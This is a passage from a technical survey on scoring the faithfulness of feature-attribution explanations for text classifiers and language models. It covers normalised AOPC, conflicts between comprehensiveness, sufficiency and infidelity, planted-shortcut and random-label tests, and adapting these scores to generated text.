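The exact version of NAOPC tries every order. Edin and colleagues say this takes N! model runs for a text of N tokens, or about 479 million for 12 tokens. A program that stores its results would need far fewer, because different orders pass through the same partial texts, and a 12-token text has only 4,096 partial texts. But that number doubles with every extra token, so computing exact limits is still impractical for a review of ordinary length.

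The other version estimates each limit by beam search, which takes about B·N² model runs for beam size B. With BERT, one graphics processor and a beam size of 5, a 100-token text took about a minute and a 512-token text about ten minutes. A thousand texts of the longer length would take about a week. The tester can reuse the limits for every attribution method applied to the same model and texts.

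An earlier correction takes much less computation, with only one extra model run per text. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, divide comprehensiveness by the null difference, which is the drop from the whole text to an empty one. They introduced the correction after finding, for example, that a model trained to detect personal attacks on Wikipedia predicted "no attack" for an empty text, so an explanation that highlighted nothing had almost perfect sufficiency for a harmless comment. After they rescaled sufficiency in the same way, such empty explanations no longer scored well.

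Dividing by the null difference would not have helped with the four small models. All of them output 1 when every feature is present and 0 when none is, so the difference is 1 and the scores would not change. This division corrects for how far the output can fall overall, while NAOPC also corrects for how soon it can fall.

### What normalising changed

Edin and colleagues tested twelve public models, built on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT or GPT-2. Six classify the sentiment of reviews, three sort AG News stories by topic, and three label SNLI sentence pairs. The eight attribution methods included LIME, Kernel SHAP, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and attention weights.

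Exact AOPC limits were computed for 339 Yelp reviews of at most 12 tokens. The upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. The models differ in both architecture and training data, so this comparison can't show which of the two caused the difference in limits.

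For longer texts, they used beam search and measured how much normalising changed the ranking of the models for a given attribution method and the ranking of the methods for a given model. The table gives the Kendall correlations between the rankings before and after normalising, where 1 means no change.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
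|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising usually changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods. Sufficiency on SNLI is an exception, and the difference for comprehensiveness on SST-2 is negligible. The lowest correlation, 0.25, makes the change in ranking look larger than it is, because only three of the models were trained on AG News, and swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of three is enough to lower the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

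The ranking of methods should be stable for a mathematical reason. For one model and one text, normalising subtracts a constant and divides by another, which can't change the order of two methods. Only an average over several texts can change it, because dividing by the range gives more weight to texts with a narrow range. Suppose a tester compares two methods on two texts:

| | Attainable range | First method | Second method |
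|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Text 2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Average AOPC | | 0.345 | 0.355 |
| Average NAOPC | | 0.70 | 0.38 |

The second method is slightly ahead before normalising and far behind afterwards. It isn't obvious which average is better. NAOPC counts both texts equally, but in text 1 the order of removal hardly affects the output, so the first method's large lead there comes from a difference of 0.08.

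Edin and colleagues recommend normalising except when comparing methods within a single model. They would normalise even when comparing two models whose training differed only in the random seed, although their twelve models include no such pair.

At least eleven studies at leading venues compare AOPC across models. In one of them, by Hase and colleagues, training the model on texts with missing words lowered LIME's comprehensiveness on BoolQ. It also lowered the best score that random search found, so the drop is poor evidence that LIME's explanations got worse.

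Researchers still make such comparisons. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five language models and measured the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of LIME and Kernel SHAP explanations on eight datasets. They conclude that explanations often become less faithful, even when accuracy is stable. They don't normalise the scores, although two of them also worked on NAOPC. Removing layers could change how many tokens a model relies on, or how the tokens interact, and either would change the scores even if the explanations described the smaller model equally well.

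### Steps that change nothing

Normalising had a smaller effect on long texts than on short ones. Edin and colleagues suggest that a model uses only a few words of a long text, so most removals change nothing and dilute the average.

For example, if the linear models gain 96 irrelevant features and the correct ranking puts them last, model A reaches a drop of 1.0 at the fourth step and stays there for the other 96. Its comprehensiveness is (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 97 × 1.0) / 100 = 0.99, and model B's is 0.996. The gap between the models shrinks from 0.15 to 0.006, which leaves little difference for normalising to correct.

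The same dilution hides errors in an explanation. Suppose a ranking for model A puts the four relevant features first but in exactly the wrong order. Without the irrelevant features, it has the lowest possible AOPC and an NAOPC of 0. With them, its AOPC is 0.98. The lowest and highest possible AOPC are now 0.02 and 0.99, so its NAOPC is about 0.99. A ranking can therefore score high on a long text because it puts relevant words ahead of irrelevant ones, even if the top few are in the wrong order.

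Dilution can't fully explain the scores on real texts, because they are often far from 1. The best method on the longer Yelp reviews was DecompX, which follows each token's contribution through every layer of the network. Its normalised comprehensiveness was 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Either DecompX ranked some important words low or these models use more than a few words.

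Stopping the curve early, as Nguyen did after ten words, reduces dilution. The limits must then cover the same steps, because the best order over the whole text may not be the best over the first ten removals.

AG News required a beam size of 1,000, while 5 was enough for the other datasets. Text length can't explain the difference, since the median AG News text had 37 words and the median IMDB review had 132. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words affect the prediction only when the tester removes them together.

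Suppose five words in a 37-word article are each enough to identify the topic. Removing any four words then changes nothing, so all 66,045 possible sets of four have the same score. A search that keeps only five of these sets will probably discard every set that is one word away from a large drop. The algorithm may add to the problem because it keeps different orderings of the same words as separate entries, although only the best ordering can matter later.

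If the search misses the best order, its upper limit is too low and the NAOPC for comprehensiveness is too high, and could even exceed 1. Edin and colleagues double the beam size until the limits barely change twice in a row. This rule is sensible, but in the five-word example the limits could stay the same over several doublings and then jump.

### What normalising does not repair

NAOPC gives all models the same lowest and highest scores, but the average score of a random order still depends on the model. In the linear models this average is exactly 0.5, because the scores of any order and its reverse average 0.5. Over all 24 orders, the average is 0.33 in the OR model and 0.67 in the AND model. Even after normalisation, a random order therefore appears twice as faithful on average for the AND model as for the OR model.

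This complicates the comparison of 0.75 with 0.44 for DecompX. Edin and colleagues suggest that attribution methods make assumptions, such as independence between features, that fit the RoBERTa model badly. But the RoBERTa model might also rely on more words that duplicate one another, which would lower the score of any ranking that isn't close to the best. Reporting the NAOPC of random orders for each model would help distinguish these explanations, and would take little extra computation once the limits are known.

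The formula is also undefined when the order of removal makes no difference. If a linear model gives all four features a weight of 0.25, every order has an AOPC of 0.625. The two limits are then equal, and NAOPC is zero divided by zero. When the limits are almost equal, tiny changes in the model's output can move the score from 0 to 1.

Unnatural inputs also remain a problem. Edin and colleagues replaced words with mask tokens, as recommended, but GPT-2 has no mask token, so for that model they used the token that marks the end of a text. GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency on SNLI were similar, perhaps because an end-of-text token in the middle of a sentence disrupts the model whichever word it replaces. Normalising can worsen the problem if the search for the upper limit finds an order that scores highly because of such disruptions. An accurate explanation would then get a low NAOPC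 because it falls short of a maximum that has little to do with how the model handles whole texts.

### Scores that rank explanations in opposite order

For the OR model, no ranking is best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The ranking x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ puts both duplicates first and has the best possible comprehensiveness, 0.60, but its sufficiency is 0.40. The ranking x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄, which starts with one feature from each pair, has the best possible sufficiency, 0.325, but a comprehensiveness of only 0.425. Normalising can't change this, since it preserves the order of the rankings on each score.

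Shanklin and colleagues prove that such conflicts also involve a third score, infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Infidelity treats attributions as predictions. If a tester removes some tokens, the sum of their attributions should equal the drop in the model's output:

infidelity = average of (predicted drop − actual drop)²

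Infidelity is an average over whichever removals the tester chooses, and lower is better. Unlike AOPC, it depends on the sizes of the attributions, so doubling them all can make the score much worse.

The proof uses one model and one input with four features, *a* to *d*. On a probability scale, the model's output is 1.00 for the whole input, 0.40 without *a*, 0.85 without *b*, 0.90 without *c* and 0.95 without *d*. With only two features left, the output is 0.05 for *a* and *b*, 0.35 for *b* and *c*, 0.30 for *c* and *d*, and 0.25 for *a* and *d*. Shanklin and colleagues compare three explanations by computing comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top two features, and infidelity for removing each feature alone.

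| Explanation | Attributions for a, b, c, d | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | a, b | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | b, c | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | c, d | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

A different explanation is best on each score. Explanation 1 consists of the leave-one-out attributions, so it perfectly predicts the effect of each single removal. But the model loses almost all its confidence when only *a* and *b* remain, so explanation 1 has the worst sufficiency. Explanation 3 has the best comprehensiveness because removing *c* and *d* leaves only *a* and *b*. Any two of the three scores rank at least one pair of explanations in the table in opposite orders.

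The example doesn't depend on the model behaving erratically, because adding a feature never lowers its output. It shows that conflicts are possible, but not how common they are. In Zhou and Shah's comparison of seven rankings on film reviews, average comprehensiveness and average sufficiency gave different orders for only one of the 21 pairs, integrated gradients and leave-one-out. Conflicts on individual texts may be more frequent, since averaging can hide them.

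Infidelity can also rank the same two explanations differently depending on which features the tester removes together. If the tester removes two neighbouring features at a time (*a* and *b*, *b* and *c*, or *c* and *d*), the infidelity of explanation 1 is 0.298 and that of explanation 2 is 0.294, so explanation 2 scores slightly better. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the choice of removals determines which attribution method is optimal. Leave-one-out is optimal for single removals, and the values that SHAP approximates are optimal for a particular weighting of random subsets. If the tester makes tiny changes instead of removals, the best explanation approaches the gradient.

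Interactions between words limit how low infidelity can go, much as they limit AOPC. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two words is present. Removing one word changes nothing, so each attribution should be 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so the attributions should add up to 1. If the tester gives these three removals equal weight, infidelity is lowest, at 0.11, when each word has an attribution of ⅓. An explanation of a linear model could reach 0 in the same test, so infidelity isn't comparable across models either.

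*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies this limit for networks that compute their output as a sum of one contribution per feature. It proves lower bounds on the total error of such sums when the true function multiplies features together, and calculates that the minimum total grows exponentially with the number of features. Part of that growth arises because the total covers every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature. Scoring *groups* of features can remove the error completely, but a list of single highlighted words can't express group scores. For the AND model, a score of 0.7 for x₁ and x₂ as a pair and 0.3 for x₃ and x₄ as a pair correctly predicts the output for every set of features that is present.

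### Choosing a score by its use

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. Faithfulness requires an explanation to make an accurate claim about the model, but highlighting a set of words leaves the claim unspecified. The claim could be that the prediction depends on these words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that these words are enough for the prediction, which sufficiency tests. Attributions could also be forecasts of how each removal would change the model's output, as infidelity assumes.

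To show how the scores differ, Shanklin and colleagues describe each one by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. AOPC and comprehensiveness, for example, count the same response and differ only in which altered inputs they include. They argue that the purpose of an explanation has to justify these choices. An author deciding which words to cut from a wrongly rejected comment needs to know what the decision depends on, while a moderator who wants a short excerpt to support the decision needs words that are sufficient for it.

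Shanklin and colleagues use credit decisions as their case study. US law requires lenders to notify rejected applicants of the principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons with a form of SHAP. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose of these notices is a reason to compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified, but that it doesn't settle how to treat interactions. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP divides the 4 equally between the two interacting factors, so each gets 2, and a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries instead. But correcting either interacting factor would remove the full 4, which would help the applicant more than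 correcting either factor named in the notice.

The example supports their claim that the choice of score has consequences, but it also shows that the intended use may do little to determine that choice. Credit notices have detailed legal rules and a stated purpose, yet these don't settle how to treat interactions. Most users of a text classifier have much less guidance. Shanklin and colleagues want researchers to publish their justification with the score. As with the choice of perturbation operator, this would help more if researchers had to commit to the justification before seeing the results.

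It is also debatable whether all these scores share one idea of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues include only scores based on a fixed model's outputs, so it isn't surprising that the scores share this standard. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that others might require an explanation to match the model's internal computation.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) also expect an explanation's correctness to depend on its use, but they object that popular methods assign importance to features that are statistically independent of what the model is meant to predict. A deletion test can reward methods for doing this, as it does with the noise features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial dataset. The disagreement is over whether an explanation should describe only the model or also what is informative in the data. Haufe and colleagues want researchers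 to define the problem formally before designing methods and scores for it.

Sarpong and Commey's more immediate advice is to report several different scores and their disagreements, which makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result. But a reader who learned that explanation 1 does best on infidelity and explanation 3 on comprehensiveness would still have to decide which claim about the model to check.

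## Tests in which the important words are known in advance

Nguyen could compare deletion scores with the true word weights of a logistic regression, but a neural network has no such weights. Researchers can instead make the important words known in advance by planting words that determine the label in the network's training data. If the network can succeed only by using those words, a good explanation should rank them first, and a good deletion score should favour explanations that do. Sarpong and Commey value such tests because human annotations alone can't show what a model relies on.

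### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, turned this idea into a protocol for choosing an attribution method. They had in mind a developer looking for shortcuts, which are crude rules that a model has picked up from its training data, such as judging a film review by a "7 / 10" somewhere in the text. The protocol works as follows:

1. Choose a type of shortcut and invent tokens for it that don't occur in the data.
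2. Copy some real texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and give each copy the label that the tokens indicate. Add the copies to the training data, which makes it 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
4. Test both models on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
5. Explain the first model's predictions on these texts and check how high the inserted tokens rank.

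Step 4 checks that the first model learned the shortcut. In every test its accuracy was at least 99.7%, while the model trained on the original data got 50%, so the rest of the text did not help predict the labels.

Bastings and colleagues used three types of shortcut. In the first, one token determines the label. In the second, a token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not indicate the label.

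They measured precision and mean rank. With two planted tokens, precision is the share of them that appear in the top two positions. Mean rank is how far down the ranking a reader must go, on average, to find them all. If the planted tokens are in positions 1 and 15, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 15. The table shows precision on SST-2's film-review sentences. "Gradient, length" is the length of a token's gradient vector, and "gradient, average" is the mean of the vector's components.

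| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
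| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The length of the gradient identified almost every planted token in BERT but only about half of those in the LSTM's two-token shortcuts. Input times gradient did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Methods that worked for one-token shortcuts did not always work for two-token ones. On the longer IMDB reviews, for example, the precision of input times gradient for the LSTM fell from 1.00 with one token to 0.35 with a token in context. Bastings and colleagues therefore recommend testing methods on the model and kind of shortcut that the developer cares about.

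LIME's precision also depended on how it removed words. For BERT and the token-in-context shortcut, precision was 0.88 when LIME replaced words with the unknown-word token, 0.63 when it deleted them and 0.62 when it replaced them with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning had included the unknown-word token but not the mask token. The mask token evidently isn't the best choice for every purpose, although it reduced accuracy comparatively little in Hase and colleagues' experiment.

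Bastings and colleagues did not compare these results with deletion scores, but their two-token shortcuts show how comprehensiveness can give a correct ranking and a wrong one the same score. Suppose a model gives a 20-token text a probability of 1.0 when both planted tokens are present and 0.5 when either is missing. A ranking that puts both tokens first has an average comprehensiveness of 0.48. So does a ranking that puts one of them first and the other last, because removing the first token already lowers the probability to 0.5. Sufficiency does distinguish the two rankings. Its average is 0.05 for the correct one and 0.48 for the other, because the probability returns to 1.0 only when both tokens are present.

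### Do the highest-scoring rankings find the planted words?

Zhou and Shah used planted words to test their beam-search ranking, which maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. They first gave every film-review sentence a random label, so that its original words no longer predicted the label. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) had introduced this kind of relabelling to force a model to rely on inserted features. Zhou and Shah then added evidence for the new label in one of three ways:

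- A short insertion adds one word to the beginning or end, such as "terrible" for negative or "excellent" for positive.
- A long insertion adds a whole sentence, such as "A total waste of time." or "I like this movie."
- Replacement changes common words throughout the text. For example, every "a", "an" or "the" becomes "a" in negative texts and "the" in positive ones. On average, the planted words make up 27% of the text.

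They made each change either to texts of both classes or only to positive texts. The table shows the precision of each ranking, and the last column shows its comprehensiveness on an ordinary sentiment model.

| Ranking | Short, both classes | Short, one class | Long, both classes | Long, one class | Replacement, both classes | Replacement, one class | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
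| Beam search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.740 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.682 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.612 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.525 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.509 |
| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.327 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.218 |

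The four methods that remove words found nearly all the short insertions, while the two gradient methods missed many of those made for one class. With long insertions for one class, beam search had the best precision, 0.92 compared with 0.84 for LIME. With long insertions for both classes, its precision was 0.67, slightly below the 0.70 of plain gradients, though plain gradients had less than half the comprehensiveness of beam search on the ordinary model.

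Zhou and Shah attribute this to a mismatch between the deletion scores and the planted evidence. When only positive texts contain an inserted sentence, deleting "I like this movie." produces a text like the negative training texts, so the probability of "positive" should fall sharply. When both classes contain one, the same deletion produces a text with no inserted sentence, and the training data included no such texts. The tester would have to add a sentence such as "A total waste of time." to make the text negative, but a deletion test only removes words.

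The comprehensiveness figures come from a different model, so comparing them with precision is only suggestive. The beam-search result is more direct, because the search maximised the deletion scores on the model with planted evidence. If putting all the planted words first gave the best score, a thorough search would have found that order. A precision of 0.67 therefore suggests that other orders often scored at least as well, although the search could have missed the best one.

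The answer key for long insertions is doubtful. One of the inserted sentences was "Surely recommend it!", and a model could recognise it from "recommend" alone. An explanation that gave "it" no weight would then be accurate but score lower on precision. This may be one reason every method did worse on long insertions for both classes than on short ones.

Beam search's lead on long insertions for one class also depends on the measure. A reader would have to go through 38% of its ranking on average to find every planted word, compared with 32% for LIME and 30% for plain gradients.

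In the one-class design, a negative text contains no planted words, and the model should call it negative because the inserted sentence is missing. Highlighting words in the text cannot show that reason, so Zhou and Shah left negative texts out of their averages.

Researchers can also plant evidence without training a new model. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) asked language models questions such as where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. They then added a passage that contradicted the model's original answer, for example by placing the club in Ankara. If the model now answered "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and an explanation should highlight that word.

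Across five models and four datasets, attention weights were the worst of four methods at ranking the answer highly. But on Qwen2.5-7B, attention had the highest comprehensiveness on both datasets for which Sun and colleagues report single-passage deletion scores. On one of them, it scored 127.9, while the other methods scored between 118.0 and 122.7. On Pythia-6.9B, attention had the lowest comprehensiveness on both datasets, consistent with its poor record at finding the answer. High comprehensiveness therefore did not reliably indicate that a method finds planted answers, although attention's poor ranking is a result across all five models and may not describe Qwen2.5-7B equally well.

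### Telling real explanations from random ones

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, asked which deletion score to trust when scores conflict. In one example, they compared four explanations of a network's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation was the best by switching point and the worst by sufficiency, while leave-one-out's was the reverse.

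To decide, Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity, which Zhao and Aletras later used on their soft scores. It is meant to measure how often a score gives a higher rating to the more faithful of two explanations. Chan and colleagues computed it for BERT and a convolutional network, using 8,000 pairs of explanations on each of three datasets. The table gives the averages for four of their six scores and the number of model runs that each score needed per text.

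| Score | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Switching point | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Class changed by top word | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which were more diagnostic and faster to compute than the switching point. The last score's figure was only 8.1% mostly because of ties, not because it usually favoured the wrong explanation. Deleting one word seldom changes the class, so both explanations usually got the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. Ties also lower the switching point's result when a text keeps its class however many words the tester deletes.

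These percentages depend on how Chan and colleagues decided which explanation in each pair was more faithful. They had no known correct answers, so they labelled an explanation from LIME, leave-one-out, gradients or integrated gradients "faithful" and one made of random numbers "unfaithful". They prove that if this labelling is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the error in diagnosticity is also at most ε. They did not measure ε, but assume it is small because attribution methods, unlike random numbers, use the model.

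Bastings and colleagues' results cast doubt on this assumption. Chan and colleagues treat averaging the components of the gradient as a faithful method, but in the LSTM trained on IMDB reviews, it ranked a single planted token 152nd on average, compared with 120th for a random order. If the real explanation were worse than the random one in a tenth of the pairs, even a perfect measure of faithfulness would reach a diagnosticity of only 90%.

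The choice of "faithful" methods may also favour deletion scores, since leave-one-out and LIME remove words too. Beating random numbers is a weak test of a score that researchers use to choose between two serious methods.

Diagnosticity also varies greatly between studies. Chan and colleagues found an average of about 76% for comprehensiveness, while Zhao and Aletras found only 39%. Zhao and Aletras used a normalised version of the score and partly different datasets, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But they also found that diagnosticity varied more between tasks than between attribution methods, so a score doesn't have one fixed level of diagnosticity.

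Chan and colleagues suggest that future work could use a linear model to provide the known answers, much as Nguyen had done with logistic regression. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) instead edits a model so that researchers know which of two explanations is faithful, but the explanations it tests are written in sentences. Shanklin and colleagues raise a more basic objection to all such checks, arguing that even a score that reliably measures one version of faithfulness may measure the wrong version for the task.

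### Data with nothing to find

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested explanations on data with no real signal. They generated texts of 20 random tokens and gave each text a random label. One dataset contained only periods and commas, another mixed "table", "the" and periods, and a third arranged a set of different punctuation marks in random order. They trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT on 8,000 texts from each dataset, with ten random seeds. As expected, the models did no better than chance.

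Since no position or token predicted the label, Kamp and colleagues reasoned that an unbiased method should spread its top-ranked tokens evenly. They measured bias as the distance from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the periods and commas, plain gradients had a position bias of 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where they strongly favoured the first token. The corresponding figures for integrated gradients were only 0.11 and 0.16. Bias towards particular tokens was greatest on the punctuation marks, where it reached 0.56 for gradients on ModernBERT.

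The deletion scores did not reflect these differences. On the punctuation marks, Kamp and colleagues computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency for only the top-ranked token. Comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01 for all six attribution methods and both models, and sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0.00. Both scores were 0.00 for plain gradients, the most biased method in most of the comparisons. They conclude that the scores can't be used to detect such biases when a model has failed to learn its task.

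However, a comprehensiveness near zero may be correct here. If the model's output hardly depends on any single token, removing one token shouldn't change the output, whichever method selected it. Sufficiency is more misleading, because a value near zero normally counts as excellent. If a model always outputs 0.5, every explanation gets a perfect sufficiency score, even a random one.

The calculation may also have hidden real effects. Kamp and colleagues describe the scores as changes in the probability of the true label, not the predicted class. In any two-class model, if removing a token lowers the probability of one class by 0.2, it raises the probability of the other by 0.2. With random labels, each class is the true one half the time, so the expected score is zero for any explanation. An average of −0.07 is hard to reconcile with an expected score of zero, so the actual calculation may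 have differed from the description.

An uneven spread also does not prove that an attribution method is wrong. A model with chance accuracy can still react strongly to the first token, even though its reactions are unrelated to the labels. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that distance from an even spread reflects both the model's bias and the method's. They argue that the methods must contribute some of that distance, because different methods gave different results for the same model.

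They also trained the models to detect statements about causes, a task that both learned almost perfectly. Each text had three sentences, which appeared in every possible order. BERT's attributions were still slightly skewed towards the last sentence, so even a model that has learned its task can show position bias.

### Where planted evidence stops being a guide

Most planted shortcuts are much simpler than the evidence in ordinary text. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, object that earlier studies covered only extreme cases. In their own study, they planted actors' names in film reviews, one appearing only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The names occurred in just 0.3% of the training reviews.

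A classifier based on GPT-2 correctly labelled 84% of positive reviews with their original names, but only 54% when they contained the "negative" actor. For negative reviews, accuracy fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" actor. The name changed many predictions, but others still depended on the rest of the review. An explanation that always ranked the name first would be right for some reviews and wrong for others, so knowing the location of the planted word is no longer enough to judge every explanation. When the names occurred in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier misclassified *every* review with a misleading name, which is closer to what happened in the earlier studies.

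A model with perfect accuracy on planted evidence may still use other words. Bastings and colleagues' models had also learned ordinary sentiment, and their average accuracy on unmodified reviews fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points. If a review contains both real praise and a planted token for "positive", the token may determine the class while the praise still adds to the model's confidence. Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when the planted tokens contradicted the original label, which suggests that the tokens usually outweighed everything else. With Zhou and Shah's random labels, other words don't help the model predict the class, but the resulting model no longer classifies sentiment as a real sentiment classifier would.

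Finding the planted words also doesn't fully explain the prediction. In the ordered-pair shortcut, an explanation that ranks the two tokens first and second has perfect precision. But a developer who sees them highlighted still doesn't know that swapping them would reverse the label.

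## Use of the scores on models that generate text

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more rather than from a short list of classes. At each step it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. In the test of Sun and colleagues, for example, a model that uses the planted passage answers "Ankara" when asked where Newport County has its headquarters. To draw a perturbation curve for this answer, a tester has to decide which output to measure, on what scale, which parts of the prompt to remove and what to put in their place.

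### One token or a whole answer

The simplest output to measure is a single next token. Here p(k) is the probability that the next token is "Ankara" after the prompt's top k tokens are removed, and the formulas for classifiers apply unchanged.

For a longer answer, the tester can keep the original answer fixed, feed it to the model after each altered prompt, and record the probability of each of its tokens. If the answer consists of tokens y₁ to yₙ, its probability is the product

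p(answer) = p(y₁ | prompt) × p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | prompt, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.000014. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) therefore uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which in this example is 0.8 regardless of the answer's length.

The geometric mean can hide a large drop in the probability of the one token that matters. Suppose that removing the passage lowers the probability of "Ankara" from 0.8 to 0.001 and leaves the other tokens unchanged. The mean falls from 0.80 to 0.21 in a five-token answer, but only to 0.70 in a 50-token answer. A fixed answer also gives the model information, because once "Ankara" has appeared in the answer, the model can predict a second "Ankara" without the passage.

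A tester who can't see the probabilities can have the model write a new answer and compare it with the original. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) does this with several similarity measures. It defines comprehensiveness as the similarity that remains after the selected sentences are removed, so a lower score is better, while a higher score is better for sufficiency. Both directions are the reverse of those in ERASER. The choice of similarity measure can also favour some attribution methods. Those that look for shared words did better with cosine similarity, which the paper puts down to overlap in wording.

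### Probabilities and their logarithms

Many testers measure the drop in the logarithm of the probability:

log-probability drop = ln p(0) − ln p(k) = ln [p(0) / p(k)]

Logarithms turn the product for a long answer into a sum, but they also change which drops count most.

| Fall in probability | Drop in probability | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.800 | 2.20 |
| 0.9 to 0.001 | 0.899 | 6.80 |

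A drop from 0.9 to 0.001 is 12% larger than a drop from 0.9 to 0.1 in probability, but about three times as large in log-probability. One such drop can determine which ranking has the larger average. Suppose one ranking lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 for each of three prompts, and another lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5 for two of them and to 0.001 for the third. The first ranking has the larger average drop in probability (0.80 against 0.57), but the second has the larger average drop in log-probability (2.66 against 2.20). The third prompt accounts for 85% of the second ranking's total drop in log-probability, and the model might still give its original answer to the other two.

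A single step can also outweigh all the others within one perturbation curve, because a drop in log-probability has no upper limit, unlike a drop in probability, which can't exceed 1.

### Substitutes for the switching point

The switching point depends on a change of class, and generated text has no obvious equivalent. Removing one unimportant word could change the most likely next token from "Ankara" to "the", but the answer might still be the same if "the" begins "the city of Ankara". If whole answers were compared instead, any rewording would count as a change. If the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the answer can change even when the prompt doesn't.

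One solution is to choose one alternative answer, which researchers call a foil, in advance. For the question about Newport County, the foil could be "Newport", the answer the model gives without the passage. The switching point is then the share of tokens the tester must remove before "Newport" becomes more probable than "Ankara". A different foil, such as "Calgary", could give a different score.

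*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead counts the cut-offs at which the prediction differs from the original. If the prediction never changes back, the share of such cut-offs is roughly one minus the switching point. This method does not require a foil, but the tester must still decide which answers to treat as the same. For longer answers, another model could judge whether the new answer still implies the original one, though the score would then depend on that model's judgement.

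### Four recent designs

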